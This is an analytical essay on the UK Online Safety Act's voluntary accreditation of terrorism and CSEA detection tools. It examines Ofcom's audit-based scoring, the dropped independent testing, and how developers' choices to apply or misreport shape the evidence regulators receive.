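# Voluntary and mandatory accreditation of AI safety tools: how a regulator-run process affects the evidence developers present

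## How the United Kingdom accredits tools that detect illegal content

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, can order an online platform to use a particular software tool to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. This order, called a Technology Notice, can apply to search engines and to "user-to-user" services such as social networks and messaging apps. Ofcom, or a person it appoints, must first accredit the tool as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology sets those standards after taking Ofcom's advice. Ofcom published its advice in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), where it wrote that it knew of no other regulator that had tried to accredit such tools.

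Developers can choose whether to apply for accreditation. A developer may be an independent vendor or a platform that built its own tool. Under Ofcom's advice, developers also supply the evidence that the assessor grades, so the scheme depends on them for both the tools and most of what the assessor learns about those tools. Economics, financial auditing and product certification have long dealt with two questions that now also arise for AI models: whether applying should be voluntary, and which kinds of process get honest evidence from applicants.

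### What the tools do and how they go wrong

A hash-matching tool recognises files that someone has already judged illegal. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every upload and looks for the same fingerprint in a database of known material. This lets platforms find identical images without a person reviewing every upload, according to *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a government explanatory memorandum on a parallel measure for intimate images. Changing a single pixel is enough to evade the simplest hashes. Perceptual hashes still work after resizing and compression, but they occasionally match two unrelated pictures. The database can also contain errors. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation complained of false entries in the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body.

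Hash matching cannot detect new material, so developers train machine-learning classifiers on labelled examples to score how likely an unfamiliar image or message is to be illegal. Someone must then choose the score at which the tool flags an item. A lower threshold catches more illegal items but also flags more lawful ones. A classifier can also miss content unlike its training examples. Another respondent warned Ofcom that a classifier built to detect sexual extortion may label the solicitation of abuse images as benign. Terrorism content is hard to classify because the same footage can be propaganda in one post and news in another.

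The share of lawful items that a tool wrongly flags is its false positive rate. In the draft standards that it attached to its advice, Ofcom defines the rate as

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{false positives} + \text{true negatives}}$$

where the true negatives are the lawful items that the tool correctly leaves alone. Because nearly everything people post is lawful, a rate that looks tiny can still produce a flood of errors. Take an invented platform with 100 million uploads a day, 1,000 of them illegal, and a tool that catches 900 of the 1,000 with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tool would also flag about 100,000 lawful uploads, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

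Each of those errors can lead to the removal of a user's lawful post. If the tool scans private messages, a moderator may also see a family photograph. The Act contains a duty to report CSEA content to the National Crime Agency, as Ofcom notes in the legal annex to its statement, so an uncorrected mistake could bring an innocent person to the attention of the police. Ofcom says accreditation was included in the Act as a safeguard against this kind of wrongful identification.

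### From the standards to a Technology Notice

Ofcom usually regulates through codes of practice, which do not involve accreditation. Since 17 March 2025 the codes have recommended that certain platforms use hash matching to find known abuse images in public content. A platform may use other measures if it records them and explains how they meet its duty. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced stronger rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against abuse imagery, says in *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* that the rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that they also ask large platforms to look for abuse images that nobody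 has hashed yet. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

The Act bars Ofcom from using a code to recommend that platforms scan private communications. A Technology Notice can cover private communications when it concerns CSEA content, which is why the accreditation scheme attracts so much argument about encryption. For terrorism content, a notice can cover only public communications. When campaigners asked for client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's phone before encryption, Ofcom replied in November that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices. Martin reports that Ofcom left the matter to section 121, the Technology Notice power.

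A notice to use an accredited tool comes at the end of a chain that runs through sections 121 to 125 of the Act:

1. Ofcom advises the Secretary of State on minimum standards of accuracy, and the Secretary of State approves and publishes them (section 125(13)).
2. Ofcom, or a person it appoints, accredits a tool against the standards (section 125(12)).
3. Ofcom picks a platform that may need a notice and obtains a report from a "skilled person", an expert it appoints to advise on whether to give the notice and what to put in it (section 122).
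4. Ofcom sends the platform a warning notice that summarises the report and identifies the tool. The platform can object and send evidence, and Ofcom must wait until the time for doing so has run out (section 123).
5. Ofcom decides whether a notice is necessary and proportionate (section 124).
6. Ofcom gives the Technology Notice (section 121), with its reasons, a deadline and details of the right of appeal (section 125(6)). The requirement can last up to 36 months.

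Ofcom accredits individual products. Cyacomb, a company that makes detection software, argued in the consultation that the Act refers to "technology", and that Ofcom could therefore accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom disagreed, saying that where Parliament wanted it to deal with kinds of technology, as in the codes, the Act says "kind of", and section 121 does not. Ofcom added that the standards exist to check that a developer has taken steps to assure the accuracy of its own tool, and that a blanket approval would defeat this purpose. Ofcom's reading means that each tool needs a developer willing to put it forward, whereas Cyacomb's would have let Ofcom accredit a method without any developer applying.

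Accreditation also takes place before anyone knows which platform the tool will run on. The draft standards cover accuracy in general, so an accredited tool may still be unsuitable for an encrypted messenger or a livestreaming site. Ofcom considers suitability when it decides whether to issue a particular notice, and may then also consider independent tests of the tool's compatibility with the platform. Section 124 lists twelve matters for that decision, including how much illegal content the platform carries, what its existing systems do, the effect on lawful expression and journalism, the risk of breaching privacy law, and whether something less intrusive would significantly reduce the illegal content.

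The Act allows one alternative to accredited tools, and only for CSEA content. Ofcom can order a platform to use its "best endeavours" to develop or source technology that meets the published standards. The platform still gets a skilled person's report and a warning notice, but Ofcom does not have to particularly consider four of the usual twelve matters: freedom of expression, privacy, journalism and less intrusive measures.

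### Three kinds of compulsion

The UK scheme is voluntary for developers, who can choose whether to submit their tools for accreditation. It does bind platforms, which must use an accredited tool, and the regulator, which cannot require a tool that lacks accreditation.

Developers are almost entirely free to decide whether to seek accreditation. Ofcom calls it "entirely voluntary", and the chapter of the Act that governs it imposes no duty to apply and no penalty for not applying. Ofcom issues notices to the providers of regulated platforms, so an independent vendor never receives one. Ofcom can order a platform with its own detection software to use somebody else's accredited tool, but cannot order it to submit its own. Ofcom says a notice would probably be unnecessary where a platform's in-house tool already works well enough.

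A platform must adopt an accredited tool only if Ofcom gives it a notice. Under the draft standards, accreditation does not mean that Ofcom has approved or endorsed the tool. A platform that receives a notice must make whatever changes to its design or operation the tool needs to work effectively, but only in the United Kingdom or as the service affects users there. The platform may use human moderators alongside the tool. Ofcom can also require it to run a complaints procedure for users whose posts it takes down. Before the notice expires, Ofcom must review how the platform has complied, and it can then issue a further notice without a new skilled person's report or a new warning.

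Ofcom cannot order a platform to use an unaccredited classifier, even if it believes that classifier is the best on the market. This limit makes a developer's decision whether to seek accreditation important. A best-endeavours notice is slightly less restrictive, because section 121 refers in that case to technology that "meets the standards" and does not use the word "accredited", but such a notice obliges the platform only to try.

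### Who accredits, and what the word means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reserves the word "accreditation" for assessors. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent and impartial, and the certifier then certifies products. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service is the national body that accredits British certifiers. By ISO's usage, Ofcom would be certifying tools rather than accrediting them. Section 125 does not require Ofcom's appointee to be accredited in the ISO sense, although Ofcom could make that a condition of appointment.

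Ofcom took no position in its December 2024 consultation on whether to accredit tools itself, and in its May 2026 statement it wrote that it had "not yet reached a view". The consultancy PUBLIC had set out the options for Ofcom in the *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025). Keeping the work in-house would give Ofcom more control but require more staff and infrastructure. Outsourcing would reduce Ofcom's workload, but it would have to supervise the quality of the contractor's work and its data handling. PUBLIC also described a hybrid, in which Ofcom keeps the sensitive functions, and raised the possibility of using different contractors for different stages.

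Respondents mostly worried about independence. Google wanted any outside assessor to prove that it neither develops detection tools nor has ties to anyone who does. The National Crime Agency asked Ofcom to ensure that, if it appointed several assessors, they would all apply the standards consistently. This request is relevant to opinion-shopping, in which a developer approaches several assessors or chooses a lenient one. Developers can't do this if Ofcom is the only assessor, but they could if Ofcom appointed several and let developers choose among them. The Act leaves that decision to Ofcom.

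### Dates and present status

Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and sections 121 to 127 took effect on 10 January 2024. Ofcom could not use the power for more than two years because there were no standards for accrediting tools. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) on the standards and on its guidance to platforms ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025. It drew over 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign by the Open Rights Group in support of end-to-end encryption. Ofcom (2026) still described this part of the regime as "not active" in its annual report to Parliament that February.

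Ofcom published its advice, with the draft standards, on 8 May 2026. The government published the final document, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. Martin reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools by 16 November. The report also doesn't mention Ofcom appointing an assessor, opening the scheme to applicants or issuing a Technology Notice. Ofcom cannot order a platform to use a tool until Ofcom or its appointee has accredited it. It can issue a best-endeavours notice before then, because that requires only the published standards.

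The scheme is unlikely to open early. Ofcom had told Parliament that it could consider developing the scheme only after the standards were published. PUBLIC estimated that design and set-up would take 6 to 14 months, and that each accreditation might then take 4 to 9 months. Counted from September 2026, those estimates would have the scheme open between March and November 2027 and the first tool accredited between July 2027 and August 2028. Ofcom's preparatory work could bring those dates forward, and a shortage of applicants could delay the first accreditation.

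## What a developer must submit and how it is graded

A developer that wants accreditation submits documents and test results, and the assessor grades them without having to run the tool. Ofcom calls this an audit-based assessment. The grading rules come from Ofcom's draft standards of May 2026, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026). The government's final text, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, replaced that draft on 4 September, and its figures are binding if the two differ.

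The draft has four Principles, which divide into sixteen Objectives:

| Principle | Objectives | Weight in the Overall Score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Performance | Performance metrics; dataset quality; reproducible performance; secondary validation | 30% |
| Fairness | Bias identification and mitigation; data processing; interpretability and explainability | 30% |
| Robustness | Secure development; consistent performance over time; incident handling and recovery; reliable operation across services and devices; detection and mitigation of threats | 30% |
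| Maintainability | Risk and update management; quality assurance and monitoring; data retention and governance; customer feedback | 10% |

Under each Objective, the developer answers a set of questions with evidence. The assessor gives 5 points for evidence that is robust and comprehensive, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 points for evidence that falls short of even the 1-point standard or "appears to contain misleading or inaccurate information".

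Only Technical Performance deals directly with how often a tool is right. Ofcom argued in *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), the consultation that preceded the draft, that test results alone are not enough, because a tool can do well in a controlled test and later lose accuracy through security flaws or bias.

The points depend more on the quality of the evidence than on the tool's accuracy. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate. A developer must report the rate, show that the tool can detect illegal content, and explain how it used the results to decide the tool was fit for its intended setting. Two tools with very different error rates could therefore earn the same grade if their developers documented them equally well.

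The Secretary of State sets the Objectives and the thresholds, but Ofcom writes the questions, which are not part of the standards. Ofcom can therefore make accreditation harder or easier by rewriting a question, without going back to the Secretary of State.

### The form and the sample questions

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) contains a specimen application form and sample questions, both of which are illustrative and may change before the scheme opens. On the form, the developer describes what the tool detects, what kinds of data it handles, where platforms have already used it and which outside software it depends on. The developer also discloses its owners, any breaches of data protection law and any criminal convictions, such as for bribery. The assessor uses these answers to sort tools into categories and to put the graded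 evidence in context, but does not score them.

The sample questions for Performance Metrics, the Objective with the highest threshold, cover five things:

1. How well the tool performs overall, including the mean and variance of its false positive rate.
2. How it copes with unusual cases in which errors are more common.
3. Whether its performance holds up over an extended period. Studies shorter than six months earn 1 point.
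4. How the characteristics of the input, such as image resolution or the length of a text, affect the results.
5. How the developer measures the tool's confidence in its own verdicts and handles uncertain ones.

An example from the 2024 consultation helps to explain why Ofcom wants other metrics alongside the false positive rate. In a set of 100 items, five are illegal. A tool that catches all five but wrongly flags ten lawful items is right 90% of the time. A tool that never flags anything is right 95% of the time and has a false positive rate of zero. The assessor needs a figure such as recall, the share of illegal items that a tool catches, to see that the second tool catches none.

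For most Objectives, a developer needs more thorough evidence to get 5 points than to get 1. On dataset quality, for instance, a developer gets 1 point if its test material mainly represents a narrow demographic, and 5 if the material spans many cultures, languages and types of harm and a diverse group of moderators has labelled it. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026) records that the regulator reworded some Objectives and questions after Cyacomb pointed out that newer tools have less evidence behind them. The new wording lets a developer rely on tests if no platform has yet used its tool at scale.

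### How the points add up

The score for an Objective is the share of available points that the developer earned. If the Objective has $n$ questions with grades $g_1, \dots, g_n$, then

$$\text{Objective score} = 100 \times \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{5n}$$

A tool needs at least 80 for Performance Metrics and at least 40 for each of the other fifteen Objectives. With five questions, Performance Metrics is worth 25 points, and a developer needs 20 of them:

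| Grades on the five questions | Points | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 20 | 80 | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 17 | 68 | Fail |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 20 | Fail |

The developer in the first row passes with no acceptable evidence on one question, while the one in the second row fails despite having some evidence on all five. A limited answer scores only a fifth as much as a full one, so a developer does better to answer four questions thoroughly than to give limited answers to all five.

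The second row also shows the best result a developer can get without independent evidence of its tool's performance. In the sample questions, Ofcom reserves 5 points on overall performance for independently verified results, and 5 points on unusual cases for evidence that includes independent evaluations. A developer with neither gets at most 1 point on each, so it scores no more than 17 points in total and fails. If Ofcom keeps this wording and assessors apply it strictly, no developer will pass on internal tests alone. However, the sample questions for Performance Metrics do not specify who may verify the results, so a developer could pick its own verifier. Opinion-shopping could then happen before the application reaches the official assessor.

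The first row also means that a developer could leave out the false positive rate, which Ofcom describes as a mandatory metric, and still score 80. Ofcom asks for the rate in the first of the five questions, and under the draft a zero on a single question does not disqualify a tool. The developer could score zero on that question and earn full marks on the other four. Ofcom could close this gap by refusing to grade an application that omits the rate.

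A developer must score at least 60 to pass a Principle. The assessor calculates this score in the same way, by pooling all the questions under the Principle, so an Objective with more questions counts for more. A developer can pass every Objective and still fail the Principle. For example, if the four technical Objectives have five questions each, a developer that scores 80 for Performance Metrics and 40 for each of the other three gets 50 points out of 100.

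Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a developer gets 40%, the lowest permitted score, for finding and correcting bias, 40% for data processing, and full marks for interpretability, which concerns whether Ofcom and platforms can understand the tool's decisions. Those scores earn 10, 10 and 25 points, for a total of 45 out of 75, or exactly 60%, which is enough to pass Fairness.

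The last requirement is an Overall Score of at least 60, where

$$\text{Overall Score} = 0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M$$

and the letters stand for the scores on Technical Performance, Fairness, Robustness and Maintainability. This requirement never decides a case. The weights sum to 1, and each Principle must already reach 60, so the lowest Overall Score that a tool can have at this point is

$$0.3(60) + 0.3(60) + 0.3(60) + 0.1(60) = 60$$

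The weights therefore have no effect on which tools pass. Maintainability counts for a tenth of the Overall Score, but a tool with 100 on the first three Principles and 59 on Maintainability fails even though its Overall Score is 95.9. The weights would matter if Ofcom ranked accredited tools by their Overall Scores, but the draft does not provide for a ranking.

The thresholds for individual Objectives affect the outcome. After the consultation, with users' rights in mind, Ofcom recommended making every Objective "no fail", meaning that a tool must reach the minimum on each one, and setting a higher minimum for Performance Metrics. Without these changes, a developer could offset poor evidence on errors with excellent documentation for another part of Technical Performance, such as dataset quality.

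### Developers that cannot see the data

Possessing child abuse images is a crime, so some developers build tools using images they are not allowed to view. A body that holds the images lawfully might run the training and testing for them. These developers may be unable to compare the tool's outputs with human judgement, check the images for bias or describe how someone else processed them.

The draft makes an exception for three Objectives: secondary validation, bias identification and data processing. The developer must first provide whatever evidence it can and look for indirect ways to obtain the rest. If it still has no evidence for a question, it must satisfy the assessor that it built the tool without access to the data, and explain how it tried to find some. The assessor then leaves the question out of the calculation.

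Excluding a question is much better for the developer than scoring it zero. Ofcom marks two of the five sample questions on bias as ones that such developers may struggle with. Suppose a developer leaves those two unanswered and gets 5, 1 and 1 on the other three. If the unanswered questions count as zeros, it has 7 points out of 25, a score of 28, and fails. If the assessor excludes them, it has 7 out of 15, a score of 47, and passes.

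The exception is reasonable, since otherwise the law against possessing the images would keep out developers that obey it. It also gives a developer with weak evidence a reason to say that it has none, because a 1 lowers the score of any developer whose other answers average more than 1 point, while an excluded question does not. The assessor has to judge whether the developer really had no access, using facts that will mostly come from the developer.

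There is no such exception for dataset quality. A developer that cannot view its training images must ask the organisation that supplied them for the information, or at least a summary. The assessor then relies on the supplier's account as well as the developer's.

### The same zero for silence and falsehood

Under the draft, a blank answer scores zero, and so does one that appears misleading. A developer with no acceptable evidence therefore loses no points by submitting something false, and may gain 5 if the assessor doesn't notice.

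A developer can still be accredited after the assessor detects a falsehood. The zero applies to a single question, and the draft has no rule for carrying it over to the others. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 give a score of 80, whether the developer honestly said it had no long-term study or was caught inventing one. An assessor that caught the developer inventing a study would presumably read the other four answers with more suspicion, but the draft does not require it to.

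A zero should arguably remain a mild penalty, because the assessor can award it when evidence merely appears misleading or inaccurate, without showing intent to deceive. A mislabelled spreadsheet could earn the same grade as a fabricated one. If every such finding made the whole application fail, careful developers with large files would risk failure with each extra document they sent, and might send less. A heavier penalty would therefore need a higher standard of proof, such as a finding that the developer knew the information was false.

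Whether lying pays overall depends on the chance of getting caught and on what a caught developer loses besides points.

### Penalties outside the score

The application form does little to deter inaccurate submissions. Someone senior enough in the developer's organisation must sign off the information, which Ofcom says will show that the submission has been through internal governance but "does not guarantee completeness or accuracy". The specimen form has no declaration that the contents are true and no warning about false statements. The signature does identify a person who took responsibility, which could later help to show who knew what.

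Ofcom also reserves the right not to consider a tool if a court, or an authority such as the Information Commissioner's Office, finds that the developer built it in breach of data protection law or other legal requirements. This provision would not apply to a developer that built its tool lawfully but exaggerated the test results.

The draft standards contain no procedure for withdrawing accreditation from a developer that lied. Ofcom's reply to consultation responses, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026), refers to a requirement for re-accreditation at set intervals and leaves the effect of software updates for later. Re-accreditation would give the assessor another chance to find a problem, though it would again rely on the developer's documents. Ofcom can also decline to put a suspect tool in a Technology Notice. The vendor would then lose the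 sales it had hoped for but face no other penalty.

Under section 109 of the Online Safety Act, a person commits a crime by giving Ofcom materially false information in response to an information notice, if they know it is false or are reckless about whether it is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An information notice is a formal demand under the Act, so a developer that lies in a voluntary application does not commit this offence.

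Ofcom could probably change that by sending the applicant an information notice about the evidence that matters most. Ofcom says it issued statutory information requests in early 2024 to ten companies that had developed detection technology, only some of which ran regulated platforms. A notice asking for the complete log of tests behind a reported false positive rate would attach criminal liability to the reply without making accreditation compulsory. It would also reduce selective reporting, because the developer would have to disclose the runs it had left out. Only Ofcom can issue these notices, so an outside assessor would need Ofcom to send one.

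General fraud law applies whether or not the application is voluntary. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A vendor that invents test results to sell its tool to platforms subject to a notice appears to commit this offence. The case is less clear for a charity that gives its tool away, because the Act counts only gains and losses of money or other property.

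Unlike the grading, fraud law distinguishes between withholding information and giving false information. Under section 3 of the same Act, failing to disclose information is fraud only where there is a legal duty to disclose it, and the draft standards do not clearly place that duty on applicants. A developer that leaves a question blank has therefore probably done nothing criminal, but one that submits its best three tests out of thirty and describes them as typical may have made a misleading representation.

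Large developers also risk prosecution under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been criminally liable if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit and it lacked reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. This would cover a major platform submitting its in-house tool, but not a small specialist vendor.

These penalties are far more serious than losing 5 points, but they apply only if someone finds the lie and proves dishonesty to the criminal standard. An assessor that sees only a test report can rarely do either.

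### The independent test that Ofcom proposed and dropped

In 2024 Ofcom consulted on a second stage, independent performance testing, that would have given the assessor its own evidence. Ofcom or a third party would have run the tools that passed the audit on data the developers had not chosen. Ofcom would have grouped the tools by the harm they address and the type of data they process, and every tool in a category would have been tested on the same data. Image classifiers for child abuse material, for example, would not have competed with text classifiers for terrorism.

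Ofcom proposed to base each pass mark on the performance of the tools that applied, and to update it as new tools arrived. It had found no agreed accuracy standard for such tools anywhere, and participants at its October 2023 workshop unanimously agreed that setting one would be difficult. The Secretary of State would have prescribed how to calculate the pass marks, but not the numbers themselves. Relative pass marks stay current without new regulations, but they make sense only if several tools apply in each category. If only one tool applies, there is nothing to compare it with, and if only a few poor tools apply, a poor tool could pass.

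Ofcom argued for testing because developers' own results are hard to interpret. According to Ofcom, a reported figure means little unless the assessor knows that the test data was representative, correctly labelled and new to the tool, and developers' results often lack this information. A developer that tests an image classifier mostly on landscapes will probably report a lower false positive rate than one that tests it on family beach photographs. Ofcom also cited *Questionable practices in machine learning*, a 2024 paper by Gavin Leech and colleagues, on cherry-picking, misreporting and contamination, in which test items leak into the training data. Ofcom provisionally concluded that "some degree of independent evaluation is necessary".

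An audit is also a form of independent evaluation, since somebody other than the developer reads the evidence. Ofcom argued that evidence of sound practice throughout a tool's development would help an assessor interpret and verify the reported results. This is partly right, because a developer that invented a false positive rate would also have to invent consistent dataset records, version histories and error logs, which takes more work and leaves more room for mistakes. But the developer supplies those records too, and it could exaggerate a result even if its development history is real.

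In May 2026 Ofcom recommended the audit alone. *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that Ofcom had rejected mandatory independent testing "for now" because of legal, technical and cost concerns. In the annexes to the 2024 consultation, Ofcom had already discussed how to source test data, check its quality, keep it up to date and reduce the risk that developers had already used it. For child abuse content, the data would have to include illegal material, and the National Crime Agency asked who would supply, check and store such datasets legally.

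The scheme is voluntary, and Ofcom wrote that it left testing out partly because the extra cost and complexity might deter developers from applying. Without applicants, it would have no accredited tools to put in a notice. Ofcom said it had tried to set standards no higher than necessary for the same reason. It therefore accepted weaker evidence to make applications more likely.

It is hard to judge whether this trade-off was worthwhile, because Ofcom had little information about the costs. In both 2024 and 2026, it did not examine in detail what either version of the scheme would cost developers, on the grounds that accreditation was optional. It also described respondents' concerns about cost as "relatively general". Ofcom may be right that testing would have deterred developers, but it published no estimate of how many.

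Without a common test, Ofcom also had no sound basis for a numerical limit on errors. It had explained in 2024 that a threshold for a metric must be tied to a specific, standardised test, because results from different datasets are often not comparable. This helps explain why the draft grades a developer's evidence about its tool's false positive rate but sets no maximum rate.

Some respondents suggested, as a compromise, that developers run their own tests on data that Ofcom specified. Videntifier, a company that makes hash-matching software, proposed using named industry databases or a standard test set. Ofcom rejected the idea, saying there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly, without processing the data beforehand or the results afterwards to improve the score. For example, a developer could remove blurred images before the test or drop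 the tool's least certain verdicts afterwards.

This is a good objection to the compromise, but it applies at least as strongly to the audit that Ofcom adopted, in which the developer both runs the test and chooses the data. A shared dataset would at least have stopped developers from choosing their own data and made their results easier to compare.

Before issuing a Technology Notice, Ofcom may consider optional compatibility tests, which could still expose an exaggerated claim before the tool reaches any users. Ofcom says it also expects to look at evidence of the tool's false positive rate at that stage. But these checks happen only if Ofcom is considering the tool for a particular platform, so a developer could hold accreditation for years without anyone else checking its figures.

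## What follows when a developer does not apply

The assessor can grade only the tools that developers submit. If nobody submits a good enough tool, Ofcom cannot order any platform to use one. Ofcom acknowledged this risk in May 2026 and said it would exist whatever standards it recommended. When a respondent worried that only a handful of tools would pass, Ofcom replied that this could happen under any approach because developers are free not to apply.

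### An empty list and a short one

Ofcom regards an empty list of accredited tools as an acceptable outcome. It wrote that if no tool met the standards, this "would likely indicate that no applicants had sufficiently accurate technology", and that its inability to require the use of one would be in line with the Act. Even if every tool fails, accreditation has worked as a safeguard by keeping inaccurate software away from users.

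This reasoning works for developers that apply and fail. If three vendors own excellent classifiers and none of them applies, the list of accredited tools is just as empty, but nobody has learned anything about the classifiers' accuracy. Ofcom's legal conclusion still holds, because section 121 makes no exception for tools that would have passed, but its explanation no longer does. Users may still be better off, since a regulator's hunch that a tool is good shouldn't be enough to justify scanning their messages. That is a good reason to check tools before imposing them, but it doesn't explain why the developer should decide whether the check happens.

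Ofcom also couldn't tell from an empty list which of these situations it was in. Ofcom noted that suitable technology may not exist yet and said it did not need to reach a view. It could learn more by sending developers information notices, as it did in 2024.

A short list of accredited tools may be more likely than an empty one, and it can leave Ofcom with only a weaker tool to require. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, 1,000 of them illegal. The best classifier would catch 950 of the illegal uploads and wrongly flag about 1,000 lawful ones, but its vendor hasn't applied for accreditation. The only accredited classifier would catch 800 and wrongly flag about 5,000. Ofcom can order the platform to use the accredited classifier or issue no order. It has to decide whether requiring the weaker tool is proportionate, and the tool's errors may mean that it isn't.

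The owner of the only accredited tool could also charge a high price to a platform under a notice. Ofcom says it will consider the cost of compliance and let platforms choose between accredited tools where several are suitable, but a platform would have no choice of tool if only one vendor had applied.

### Orders that do not need an accredited tool

For CSEA content, Ofcom can still order a platform to use its best endeavours to develop or source a tool that meets the standards. Ofcom must set a reasonable period for each step, taking into account the platform's size, its capacity and how far the technology has developed. A small forum and a global messaging company could therefore get very different timetables.

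The Act uses the word "source" and does not say that the tool must be accredited, so the platform could buy a classifier whose vendor never applied for accreditation. Someone would still have to show that the classifier meets the standards, and the platform could demand that evidence as a condition of the purchase. A vendor that ignored the regulator might cooperate with a large customer. If the vendor refused to sell, the platform could probably comply with the notice by showing that it had tried to buy the classifier.

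The academics Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn told Ofcom that it was uncertain what would happen once the platform had a tool, and that a further notice might skip some of the safeguards. Ofcom could order the platform to use the new tool only if someone had first got it accredited. If the platform built the tool itself and declined to apply, Ofcom would still be unable to require its use.

Ofcom may not give a best-endeavours notice soon. The Act would already let it do so, but Ofcom's published timetable places the use of Technology Notices after the accreditation of tools. Ofcom has also said that it would typically consider freedom of expression and privacy before giving a best-endeavours notice, although the Act does not specifically require this.

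Ofcom cannot issue a best-endeavours notice for terrorism content. If no developer of a terrorism classifier applies for accreditation, Ofcom cannot order a platform to use, build or look for one.

### Detection under the Codes of Practice

Ofcom can also recommend detection tools in its Codes of Practice, and these tools do not need accreditation. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Ian Murray (2026), told Parliament on 16 November that he was laying one new Code and amendments to four others. These contain the stronger rules on abuse images and recommend that certain platforms use hash matching to find known terrorism content.

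The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the new Code, which covers previously unknown content, as a Code for user-to-user services, so it does not apply to search engines. Parliament has 40 days to object. If neither House objects, Ofcom may issue the Codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later.

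Under these Codes, no official assessor checks individual tools. In the version Ofcom consulted on in June 2025, each platform would have decided for itself whether sufficiently accurate, effective and unbiased technology existed and, if so, deployed it. However, Ofcom did judge whole classes of tools. Martin reports that Ofcom dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive detection to other harms.

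Ofcom can order a platform to use a tool only if the tool is accredited, but it can recommend unaccredited tools to many platforms in a Code. The legal difference is that a platform may depart from a Code. But the law treats a platform that follows the Code as complying with the relevant duties, so many platforms will probably follow it. The tools could therefore affect a large number of users without any official check of their error rates.

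The Codes are also weaker than a notice. According to Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism and/or CSEA content* (2024), its draft guidance to platforms, Ofcom can consider a notice without first having a concern about compliance. To enforce the duties behind a Code, it must show that the platform's own measures fall short. Martin reports one exception to the new measures, for cases where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. High costs or a need to redesign the service would not justify an exception on their own.

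Ofcom may not use the Codes to recommend scanning private communications or their metadata. According to Martin, Ofcom's revised guidance offers a partial substitute for scanning in encrypted group chats. A platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with users' privacy.

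The table shows which powers remain for user-to-user services, assuming that the November measures take effect.

| Content | Notice to use an accredited tool | Best-endeavours notice | Proactive detection under the Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSEA, public | Yes | Yes | Known images and links; new images |
| CSEA, private | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terrorism, public | Yes | No | Known material only |
| Terrorism, private | No | No | No |

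A developer's refusal to apply matters least for abuse images posted publicly, which many platforms should soon be scanning for anyway. It matters more for private messages, where Ofcom would have only the best-endeavours notice, and for new terrorism content, where it could not require or recommend proactive detection.

### Three tools outside the scheme

A vendor with a good classifier can keep selling it to platforms without ever applying for accreditation, since it is legal to sell and use unaccredited tools. If a platform uses the classifier well, Ofcom will probably see no need to issue a notice. If another platform refuses to use any classifier, Ofcom can order it to adopt a competitor's accredited product or, for CSEA content, to use best endeavours to develop or source technology.

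A platform that keeps its in-house tool out of the scheme is in a different position, because Ofcom already regulates the platform. The skilled person's report that precedes any notice may examine how well the tool works, even if it is not accredited. Several respondents told Ofcom that in-house tools are the most effective because engineers build them around one platform's content and systems.

The platform may also have a legal reason not to apply. If the in-house tool it already uses were accredited, Ofcom could order the platform to use it more effectively and specify how, which Ofcom cannot do with an unaccredited tool. Ofcom could still order the platform to adopt somebody else's tool, but would have to show that this was necessary and proportionate despite the system already in place. Other platforms are also disadvantaged, because Ofcom cannot order them to use an in-house tool that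 its owner never submitted, even if the owner would have licensed it.

An open-source tool may have nobody to decide whether to apply. Anyone can download and change the code, and the original programmers may have moved on. Ofcom says that such a tool is eligible only if it has a clearly identified owner, or a party responsible for its development and maintenance. This makes sense for an audit that covers updates, incidents and security, since somebody has to handle these after the tool passes. But an accurate tool can be ineligible because nobody has taken responsibility for it.

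A charity, a platform or a group of platforms could solve this by adopting the code and applying as its sponsor. One respondent suggested that Ofcom keep costs down for smaller platforms by giving priority to open-source tools, and cited ROOST, an initiative that expands access to free safety software. Ofcom has not yet set any priorities. On Ofcom's reading of the Act, accreditation would cover the sponsor's product, so a platform that altered the code might need its own accreditation.

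### Ways to reduce the developer's control

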